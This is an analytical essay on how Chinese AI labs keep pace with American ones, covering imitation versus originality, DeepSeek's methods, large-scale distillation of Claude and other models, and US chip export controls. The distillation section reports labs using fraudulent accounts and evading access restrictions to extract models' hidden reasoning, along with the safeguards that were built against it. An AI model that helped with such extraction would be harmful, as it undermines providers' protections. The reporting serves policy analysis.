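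Epoch also found that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on compute for experiments than for final training runs, so whatever they learn from American labs has not removed their need to experiment. This is consistent with the long list of failures behind R1. The finding doesn't show how much more the two companies would have to spend if they had nobody to learn from, so it can't be used to measure the benefit.

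Finally, rich labs also read poor labs' papers, and researchers move in both directions. If both sides gain equally from each other's ideas, a lab with ten times as much compute keeps that tenfold advantage.

This last argument is sound, but it is about how far Chinese labs lag, not how fast they improve. If American and Chinese labs learn equally from each other, neither will gain on the other, but both will improve faster than they would alone. Epoch therefore makes a strong case that following cannot bring Chinese labs level with OpenAI, but a much weaker one that it doesn't speed them up. The tenfold figure also comes from two of the smaller Chinese companies, and ByteDance and Alibaba have far more money.

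### A preference for safer problems

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Z.ai held the AGI-Next summit in Beijing. On a panel there, researchers from Z.ai, Alibaba, Tencent and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology discussed what China would need to move from following to leading. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) and Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) provide separate English versions of the discussion, which agree on the main points.

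Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI to lead AI research at Tencent, gave the clearest answer when he said that people in China prefer to work on safer problems. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, is very difficult, but he said Chinese teams were confident they could master it within months once somebody had proved that it worked. Few wanted to work on long-term memory, or on models that keep learning after their release, because nobody knew whether either could be done. When the moderator asked which company was most likely to start the next big direction, Yao chose OpenAI.

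Yao's answer supports both views of following. Chinese labs catch up quickly on proven ideas but hesitate to try unproven ones. He blamed this on the economy, business culture and a shortage of people willing to take big risks, not on watching America. He thought time would help, since OpenAI had begun this kind of work in 2022 and Chinese labs only in 2023. He also said American labs may differ more from one another than they do from Chinese ones.

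Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and called even that very optimistic. His main reason was compute. He thought America had ten to a hundred times as much, and that labs such as OpenAI could use a large part of theirs for next-generation research, while his own company needed nearly all of its compute to serve existing commitments. A lab in that position would avoid risky projects even if it paid no attention to OpenAI, so Lin's account is a serious alternative to the idea that following American labs causes the caution.

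Tang Jie, who founded Z.ai, warned that the gap with America "might still be widening". His warning is more believable because Z.ai had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, which gave him good reason to sound optimistic. But it is weak evidence about the effects of following proven ideas, because Tang was arguing that the strongest American models are mostly closed and that success with open models had led Chinese developers to overestimate themselves.

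His account of Z.ai's chatbot is better evidence for the second view. Z.ai was among the first Chinese companies to build a chatbot in 2023, and rushed to get it online. When it launched around August or September, about a dozen Chinese models were already on the market, and none attracted as many users as its makers had hoped. ChatGPT's huge audience hadn't proved that a dozen Chinese chatbots could each find one. Z.ai concluded that chat alone doesn't solve real problems, and after long internal arguments at the start of 2025 it bet on programming.

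The moderator, Li Guangmi, suggested that Chinese labs might have given exploration a lower priority because they first had to catch up in general ability. If he is right, following proven ideas crowds out new ones only temporarily, and Chinese labs should explore more as they approach the frontier.

### Liang's complaint about imitation

Liang had made a sharper version of this argument in the July 2024 interview, when few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek. He said the real gap between China and America was one of originality versus imitation, rather than the year or two people often cite, and that China would always be a follower unless this changed. He thought Chinese technology companies had grown used to letting others innovate while they made money from applications. In his view, they had plenty of capital but lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented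 people.

Liang also described a drawback of following. Most Chinese companies at the time copied the design of Meta's Llama because Meta had published it, but he estimated that Llama was two generations behind the best models in how cheaply it could be trained and run. Followers can copy only the designs they can see, so these companies were copying one that was already out of date.

Liang estimated that even the best Chinese labs needed roughly four times as much compute as the world's best labs to get the same result, while having far less of it. He attributed one doubling to weaker model designs and training methods, and another to poorer use of data. These figures are his own guesses, and he was presenting DeepSeek as the exception, so they are better evidence of his reasoning than of the true gap.

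### What Chinese labs have invented

The simplest test of the second view is to look for Chinese inventions that other developers use. There are several, many of them from DeepSeek.

As a model writes, it keeps a record of the text so far, which takes up a lot of memory when the text is long. In May 2024, DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention, a method that compresses this record. According to the introduction to Liang's interview, it uses 5% to 13% as much memory as the usual method. Together with a new mixture-of-experts design, it allowed DeepSeek to charge one yuan for a million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

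The idea came from a young researcher who had been studying how attention methods were evolving and decided to design an alternative. A team then spent months getting it to work. He could hardly have done this without paying close attention to other people's research, much of it American, so in this case following the field led to something new.

Others built on DeepSeek's work. Moonshot used DeepSeek's attention method in Kimi K2, and Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, applied the training set-up from the same DeepSeek paper to his own models. Guo and colleagues list later projects based on R1, including one from Hugging Face. GRPO has also become standard enough that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since expanded, explains DeepSeek's recipe stage by stage. OpenAI had kept its own recipe secret, so many academics and smaller companies learned from a Chinese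 lab how to train a reasoning model.

Moonshot's best-known contribution is harder to classify because it built on someone else's idea. An optimiser is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Moonshot used one called Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and Yang told the AGI-Next audience that it made training twice as efficient for each token of text. Keller Jordan, a researcher in the United States, had introduced Muon with several collaborators in late 2024, for much smaller models. At Moonshot's scale it made training unstable, and the company invented a fix, QK-Clip, that let the run finish. Following was especially useful here because Moonshot solved the problems that kept a proven small-scale idea from working on a large model.

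Yang also presented Kimi Linear, a new attention mechanism that he said was six to ten times faster than the standard kind and better on long tasks. These are a founder's claims about his own product, and they don't show whether anyone else has adopted it.

These inventions rule out the crude version of the second view, in which Chinese labs only copy. But nearly all of them make a known kind of model cheaper to train or run, as one would expect from labs short of chips. Lin made the same point at the summit, saying that poor labs have to fit their algorithms closely to their hardware, while rich ones have little reason to do so. Epoch AI notes that the biggest advances, including modern language models and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

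No Chinese lab has yet opened a direction as important as reasoning, so a narrower version of the second view still holds. But this is weak evidence about Chinese habits, because Epoch's list contains only a handful of advances, all from two companies. Anthropic, Meta and xAI aren't on the list either, and hardly anyone attributes their absence to watching OpenAI too closely.

### Two meanings of pace

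There is fairly good evidence that following proven ideas helps a lab catch up with others faster. R1 came within months of o1, using a fraction of the compute o1 likely needed, and Yao expects the same for any proven idea. The evidence that following delays a lab in opening its own directions is mostly testimony from people who also name other causes, above all a shortage of chips.

The two views can both be true. They conflict only over people and compute, and reading American papers uses little of either. Committing most of a lab to matching a rival's latest result takes far more, and labs vary widely in how far they do that. Yao singled out DeepSeek for caring less than others about test scores and more about what was the right thing to build.

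For a lab that wants to lead, the balance between following proven ideas and developing new ones matters more as it gets closer to the frontier. Epoch AI points out that copying a rival's methods or outputs mainly helps a lab catch up, and only new methods of its own give it a chance to overtake. Original work can be worthwhile even for catching up. DeepSeek developed GRPO to make training cheaper. Seven months later, when OpenAI showed with o1 that a particular problem was worth solving, DeepSeek already had an algorithm for it.

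## How much training on American models' outputs speeds Chinese labs up

A lab that knows a rival's method works still has to make or buy training examples for its own model. Distillation is a cheaper way to get them: the lab asks the rival's model questions and trains on the answers. American companies and officials accuse most of the leading Chinese labs of doing this on a very large scale. They have good evidence that it happens, but much less evidence of how much it speeds the labs up.

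### Where a stronger model's outputs help

When Google researchers developed distillation in 2015, they trained a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one gave to each possible answer. Companies that rent out their models do not reveal enough information for this. A lab that distils Claude today instead saves Claude's text answers and trains its own model to write similar ones, as Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

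A lab can add a stronger model's outputs to its pretraining data, or use that model to remove errors and duplicates from data it already has. Labs mainly use the outputs later, in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate good solutions to particular problems. The most valuable examples include the reasoning behind each answer, which OpenAI began to hide with o1.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, by contrast, the model has to make its own attempts at each problem, because the training makes its successful attempts more likely and its failures less likely. A solution written by Claude isn't one of those attempts, and may be something the model would almost never write itself. According to Lambert, producing the attempts takes most of the compute in this stage, and a lab cannot avoid using that compute by distilling.

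The examples a model trained on earlier still affect how well it starts reinforcement learning. Under DeepSeek's algorithm, a model that fails all 16 attempts at a problem learns nothing from it. If the lab first trains the model on some of Claude's solutions, the model might succeed in two of the 16 attempts and learn from those. A stronger model can also write new problems or grade answers that no simple program can check. For example, it can judge whether a large piece of software still works after a model has translated it into another programming language. Distillation can therefore help with most of the work around reinforcement learning, but the model being trained must still make the attempts itself.

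### What American companies and officials allege

According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese labs. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The labs mostly wanted Claude's skill in reasoning, programming and using software tools.

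One episode in that report shows competitive monitoring directly affecting training. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to the new model.

By September, the numbers were far larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed new campaigns to seven Chinese labs and gave totals for five of them. The periods differ, so daily averages make the comparison fairer:

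| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The other two labs were MiniMax and SenseTime, an older Chinese AI company.

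Anthropic had already complained about Alibaba in a letter to two US senators on 10 June. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, the letter cited 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Unless that figure was a severe undercount, more than 120 million followed by the end of July, so the accusation did little to deter Alibaba.

An exchange does not always yield a training example. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept at least some of those answers for training. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software and research new model designs. All these uses could speed a lab up, but only some are distillation.

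The US government made its own accusation on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and another start-up, StepFun. MeriTalk reports that the agencies accused the companies of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models.

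That claim is much stronger than the traffic figures can support, because the number of questions a lab asked doesn't show how much its model improved. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been more careful in an April memo. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports his view that the copies lack the originals' full abilities but let their makers sell something similar for less.

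### The replies, and ByteDance's refusal

China's foreign ministry called the September accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance (Osmonbekov, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, 2026). The commerce ministry called them "groundless and legally unsound" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). In the quoted remarks, both ministries rejected the whole charge without disputing any particular number.

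Anthropic can see its own traffic and says it traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek, so its figures for the volume are more believable than a general denial. Its view of how much that traffic helped the Chinese labs deserves more caution. Anthropic wrote in February that the labs' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, and used this claim to defend the export controls it has long supported.

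ByteDance offers a partial comparison with labs that distil. According to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), its leaders told staff that the company doesn't distil, and they now want to build models of five to ten trillion parameters. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies named ByteDance, which is consistent with the claim that it doesn't distil. The weakness of its language models may come as much from not distilling Chinese models, which its ban also covers, as from not distilling Claude.

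### The case for a large boost

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest argument that distillation matters a great deal. It argues that each stage of training builds on the last. A model that has learned from better examples can solve more problems during reinforcement learning, so it learns from harder ones. The lab can then use those solutions to pretrain its next model, which starts from a higher level. A small early advantage could grow with each round. Other Chinese labs can share in it by distilling the first lab's open-weight model, without ever using Claude.

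The labs also seem to have collected plenty of data. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together had gathered 150 to 400 billion tokens by February. CNAS compares this with the data DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning, which Epoch AI puts at 6.4 billion tokens. On Lambert's assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Much of that may be repetitive or useless for training, but Alibaba was unlikely to run short of examples.

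Distillation also gives a lab more compute. Generating training examples with its own model would tie up chips it needs for other work, while Claude's answers come from chips in somebody else's data centre. Lambert thinks this is especially attractive to labs that have more money than they can spend on chips. DeepSeek has been in that position since its fundraising.

In Anthropic's experiments, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, while a model trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%, according to a Chinese account of the results (许, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*). *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar advantage for full reasoning, which persisted after a little reinforcement learning.

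The 8.6-point difference is large enough to explain why labs go to so much trouble to get Claude's reasoning. But both of Anthropic's student models had learned from Claude in some form, so the comparison measures how much full reasoning adds beyond summaries, not how a lab would do without Claude's help.

CNAS also argues that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for capable companies in a fiercely competitive market to distil so heavily if it did not help them. This is a persuasive reason to think distillation helps, but even a small benefit would justify it if it costs a lab very little compared with training a model.

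CNAS acknowledges that the effect is hard to measure. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without it, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models does not settle the question. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, but this could be because those skills are easy to distil or because Chinese labs put their limited compute into the skills customers pay for.

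### The case that the boost is oversold

American labs need worked examples too, and they pay people to write many of them. Companies such as Scale AI, Surge and Mercor hire experts in mathematics, medicine, law and finance to solve problems and explain their reasoning. China has plenty of people who could do the same work. On this view, a Chinese lab distils Claude because it is cheaper and quicker than managing thousands of experts, and would hire experts if it lost access to Claude.

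CNAS instead takes the immaturity of China's data industry as a sign that the labs depend on distillation. Both readings fit the facts, since an industry that stays small because a cheaper substitute is available can grow if the substitute disappears. Growth would take time, though, because Chinese labs had only recently begun serious work on data labelling when Liang Wenfeng spoke to his investors in May.

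DeepSeek's R1 is the best evidence that a lab can build a reasoning model without training on another model's reasoning. DeepSeek trained one version without any worked examples of reasoning, and it scored within two points of the finished R1 on AIME. DeepSeek published the method, so any lab that loses access to Claude can start from it.

That result came from mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. In 2026, the labs have mostly used Claude to improve coding agents, which may have to take hundreds of steps before anyone can tell whether they have succeeded. A weak model might never finish such a task by luck. A lab can still let it try many times, train it on the few successes and repeat, but that takes a lot of compute, which most Chinese labs lack. So examples from a stronger model are probably more useful for agents than they were for R1.

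Another reason to doubt a large effect is that reinforcement learning is seldom held back by a lack of good examples. Labs find it harder to build enough varied tasks and to write automatic checks that a model can't cheat. Claude's answers to ordinary questions don't solve these problems, but Claude can do some of the programming, and Anthropic says Alibaba used it to help build tasks for reinforcement learning. Chinese models could take over part of that job. Osmonbekov quotes Ameya Kanitkar of Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI, who finds that GLM-5.2 and recent Kimi models handle around 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well".

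Lambert also thinks people exaggerate how easy distillation is. A particular teacher model's outputs can unexpectedly make a student model worse, and it takes research to find out which data helps. He thought the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have a negligible effect on its next model. He accepted that distillation could greatly improve a skill that a lab had no method of its own to train, but he did not consider it crucial to the Chinese labs' post-training.

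His judgement about DeepSeek now needs some revision, since Anthropic counted 80 times as many exchanges from the company in two weeks of July. But DeepSeek released its V4 preview in April, so the July traffic can't explain how good V4 was.

Some of the Chinese labs' progress can't have come from distillation. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had found ways to reduce the computation that attention requires to about a tenth. Claude's answers contain nothing about how Anthropic built Claude, so a lab can't learn a more efficient design by training on them.

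Moonshot's experience suggests that distillation has limits even for a lab that uses it heavily. 虎嗅网 describes Kimi K3 as a correction to an earlier strategy of catching up through distillation and reinforcement learning. Moonshot's researchers wrote that quick gains from letting models think for longer had hidden that they were doing too little pretraining, and that this had helped widen the gap with the frontier. K3 put scale first and came close to the best American models. But Anthropic attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, and K3 came out on 16 July, so K3 doesn't show that the company could do without distillation.

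### Epoch AI's estimate

In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to quantify the benefit. It began with R1, whose outputs DeepSeek had used to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The table shows how these smaller models scored on three tests: AIME; MATH, a set of mathematics problems easier than AIME's; and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token.

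| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The benefit of distillation varies so much between tests that the compute it saves on any one of them is a poor guide to general ability. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model comes within five points of R1 on MATH but scores 22 points lower than R1 on science, and the smallest distilled model gets most AIME problems wrong. Epoch found that the distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given GPQA score, but at least hundreds of times less to reach a given MATH score.

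So Epoch looked for cases that covered a wider range of skills. Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its makers combined distillation with other techniques, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in training tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch treats as distilled versions of larger ones, probably have several times fewer parameters. When people compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, they preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, although some mini models are clearly worse at recalling facts.

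From these cases, Epoch concluded that distillation can probably reduce the compute a lab needs several-fold, but not tenfold. Suppose a Chinese lab has a tenth of its American rival's compute, and distillation lets it reach the same result with a quarter of the compute it would otherwise need. Its effective disadvantage would shrink from ten times to two and a half. That would be a larger gain than any Epoch credits to copying published ideas, but the lab would still be behind.

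Epoch itself calls the estimate rough. It is unclear how to convert savings in tokens, parameters and compute into one another. The R1 students were also trained on the outputs of a model whose full reasoning anybody can read, while Anthropic tries to hide Claude's. Those students were small, whereas Moonshot and Alibaba are now training models with trillions of parameters, and nobody has shown that a saving measured on a small student carries over to a model of that size. A fourfold saving in compute also doesn't make a lab four times faster, since the lab still has to run its own reinforcement learning and find out what works.

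Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, reached a similar conclusion but did not give a figure. In her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she said that distillation clearly gives Chinese labs a boost, but is unlikely to be the only factor, or even the main one, in how quickly they follow American companies. She thought several others mattered at least as much, including innovation by Chinese researchers and other ways of obtaining secrets. In 2023, for example, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took details of how it develops its technology. Two weeks before the hearing, other hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, much of it probably useful for training models.

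Toner spoke before Anthropic published its much larger September totals, which make it harder to dismiss distillation as a side activity. But the totals don't refute her claim about how much distillation helps the labs, because they measure only how much the labs collected. Even Wildeford and Bearman, who want Washington to respond forcefully, call the size of the effect "unclear and disputed" in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*.

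### What tighter access has changed so far

The American companies have recently become much better at protecting their models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, gives early evidence that new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Anthropic now limits what new customers can do with the hidden reasoning, blocks requests that try to extract it, and charges for many of the requests it blocks. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's own testers extracted protected reasoning in 54.0% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra.

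These measures have drawbacks. According to 许, Anthropic has said publicly that it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. O'Shei complains that restricting access to a model's reasoning also hurts honest customers, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an automated job is going wrong.

The difference between a 90% and a 99% cut in the tokens a lab can collect could matter more than it seems. Epoch estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A 90% cut would have left MiniMax with 10 billion, still more than twice what distilling R1 takes, while a 99% cut would have left it with 1 billion, which probably would have hurt but may not have been decisive. The threshold is uncertain because the models that labs want to copy now are more complicated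 than R1 and may need more data.

Labs can also switch to another American model when one is well protected. When Z.ai tried to distil the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's safeguards made the results so poor that Z.ai gave up. Its staff moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because they thought those had weaker protection. Strict limits at one company may therefore do little until the others adopt them. Even if they all did, Chinese labs could still use one another's open-weight models and the outputs they had already collected.

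American law has moved more slowly. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that, as of June 2026, export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation. In his April memo, Kratsios announced plans to help American companies and hold foreign distillers to account. That month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish foreign distillers.

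Wildeford and Bearman propose putting the labs on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, imposing financial sanctions on them and checking the identity of customers who use a lot of AI. The blacklist alone seems unlikely to deter them. Z.ai has been on it since January 2025, and in the summer of 2026 it was still sending Claude an average of 200,000 requests a day. Identity checks would restrict access more directly, but they would also burden ordinary customers.

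Nobody has yet shown that Chinese labs slowed down after American companies tightened access. Anthropic and OpenAI have measured how much less reasoning outsiders can extract, but not whether any Chinese model is worse or came out later as a result. It is also too early to expect much effect. Some of Anthropic's most important limits apply only to accounts opened after 31 August. Alibaba had made 151 million exchanges with Claude by the end of July and could have used them to train Qwen4-Max, which it launched on 16 November.

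Models whose makers had to gather most of their examples after October will be a better test. If losing access to Claude's reasoning matters a great deal, the labs Anthropic named should lose ground in agentic coding, the skill they worked hardest to copy, while ByteDance should be largely unaffected if it really doesn't distil.

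## How American chip controls change the pace, and how labs plan around them

A Chinese lab needs chips to train on Claude's answers, no matter how many it collects. Some analysts think American limits on those chips affect the pace of Chinese AI far more than anything the labs learn by watching America. They think attention to policy matters mostly for timing.

### Four years of rules and reversals

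The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the chip rules. The table follows the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, but leaves out most decisions about chipmaking tools and individual companies.

| Date | What Washington did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips | Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips |
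| October 2023 | Restricted the A800 and H800 too | Nvidia made the H20, a cut-down H100 |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip | Huawei drew on foreign memory it had stockpiled |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered cloud access | The Trump administration never applied it and formally withdrew it in November 2026 |
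| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 and refused to grant one | Nvidia began planning other chips for China |
| Summer 2025 | Allowed H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds | Chinese regulators raised security concerns about the chip |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Allowed sales of the more powerful H200 for 25% of the proceeds | Beijing set up its own approval system for chip imports |
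| November 2026 | Required licences for data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies | Oracle reportedly cancelled a lease with Tencent |

The early limits still let Chinese labs buy capable chips. DeepSeek trained R1 on the H800, which Nvidia had designed to be just weak enough to export legally to China.

Beijing has also kept chips out, which accounts for part of China's shortage of Nvidia's H200. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold no H200s in China by 24 February, more than two months after President Trump said he would allow the sales. By May, Washington had reportedly approved sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But in November an estimated 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for the Chinese government to let them in. According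 to the Congressional Research Service, Beijing uses its approvals to press Nvidia for better chips and to protect demand for Chinese ones.

The November 2026 rule deals with chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing limits this way.

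According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies once a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores roughly 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. The 512 chips that DeepSeek used for R1's main reinforcement learning runs would fit under it, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI.

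Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Most of the rule's effect on Chinese labs is therefore still to come.

### How much compute China has

Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak speed by the H100's. This allows a rough comparison of different chips but leaves out memory and software.

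Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5% at the end of 2025 and says it has fallen over time.

The lower figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A count of chips inside China also misses those that Chinese labs rent in Malaysia or Thailand. Because of these gaps, nobody has a good measure of the compute that American officials are trying to limit.

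The controls don't explain the whole gap either. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Start-ups with so little revenue would buy fewer chips than their American rivals even if Washington let them buy any chip. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, by contrast, has raised more money than he can quickly spend on chips. Alibaba and ByteDance can draw on profits from their other businesses, so they are probably limited more by access to chips than by money.

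### What a shortage does to a lab

Liang blames almost all of DeepSeek's lag on having a twentieth of its American rivals' compute. Lin Junyang said that customers used up most of the Qwen team's compute, and the developers Nathan Lambert visited in the spring also said their main limit was access to Nvidia chips. Liang was raising money when he gave his explanation, but the others weren't, so their agreement makes it more believable.

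Tencent's Yao Shunyu only partly agreed. In ChinaTalk's translation of the AGI-Next panel, he said China's main bottlenecks in compute were chip software and chip production, especially the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. But he thought the reluctance to take risks mattered more.

A shortage of chips can make labs more cautious, because it limits what they can test. Lin told the same audience that in 2023 his team didn't have the compute to run every experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, so it tried ideas on one with 1.8 billion. This saves a lot of compute, but some ideas, such as DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, work only on larger models. If DeepSeek could have run only small tests, it might have concluded that the method didn't work. A lab can wrongly reject ideas this way without ever finding out, and the loss won't appear in any count of delayed releases.

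There is also some direct evidence about releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot's plans, who say the company usually leaves six months between major models and expects this to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The sources are anonymous, and the forecast describes a worst case that hasn't happened. Still, Moonshot has little to gain from telling Washington that the rule would work, which makes the forecast more believable.

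Z.ai's case is more mixed. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026, but missed the date. One person blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation. The new rule can't be the main cause so far, because it had been in force for only a week, but the same person said it could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

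Meanwhile, on 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4. It built the model on an existing one with 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. A count of releases would therefore show no slowdown, even though Z.ai's biggest project was late.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes companies losing access to rented chips and distilled data in the same month. If their next models are late, it will be hard to tell which loss caused the delay.

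### Buying early and renting abroad

Companies that track American policy can prepare for new chip controls. The Congressional Research Service notes that controls take time to write, and that Washington sometimes lets sales continue for a while after the controls take effect. Chinese buyers can use that time to stock up. Resellers such as Lenovo and Supermicro normally hold far more chips than they are currently selling, and may have supplied some of the stockpiles. China's competition regulator also helped buyers prepare in 2020, when it approved a takeover by Nvidia on the condition that Chinese customers could buy a year's supply of its chips.

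Huawei is the best-measured example, although it mostly stockpiled parts. It built up large stores of foreign memory and processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, partly through smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung memory left over when controls on it began at the end of 2024, and memory smuggled in 2025, could support 430,000 of the 1.5 million AI chips Huawei will make in 2026. Epoch expects Huawei to use up the stockpile by the end of that year. Planning ahead delayed the controls' effect by about two years, but the shortage of memory remains.

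Nvidia's customers also look for chips that fall just inside the rules. In September 2026, Nvidia released the RTX Pro 5500, an office workstation chip that can also run AI models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent reportedly ordered up to three million, though Beijing was still deciding whether to allow the purchases.

Renting abroad gave the labs better chips than they could buy at home. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, reportedly provided $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to data centres in Southeast Asia that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent used. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had used Blackwell chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. Moonshot may also have had access to about 20,000 H200s through Alibaba, according to one report. If both accounts are right, Kimi K3's success is weaker evidence of what Chinese labs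 can do under the controls than it first seemed, because some of the controls hadn't constrained Moonshot.

The labs had plenty of warning that Washington might end this. A bill to restrict remote access passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but stalled in the Senate (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The House passed a revised version in January 2026. Even so, in September Tencent reportedly signed a five-year lease for several of Oracle's data centres in Southeast Asia. Oracle cancelled it two months later under pressure from the administration.

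Tencent may have expected the bill to fail again, or hoped that a signed contract would protect it. Following the news helps less against this kind of rule, because a company that buys chips before a ban usually keeps them, while one that rents can lose access as soon as the owner needs a licence.

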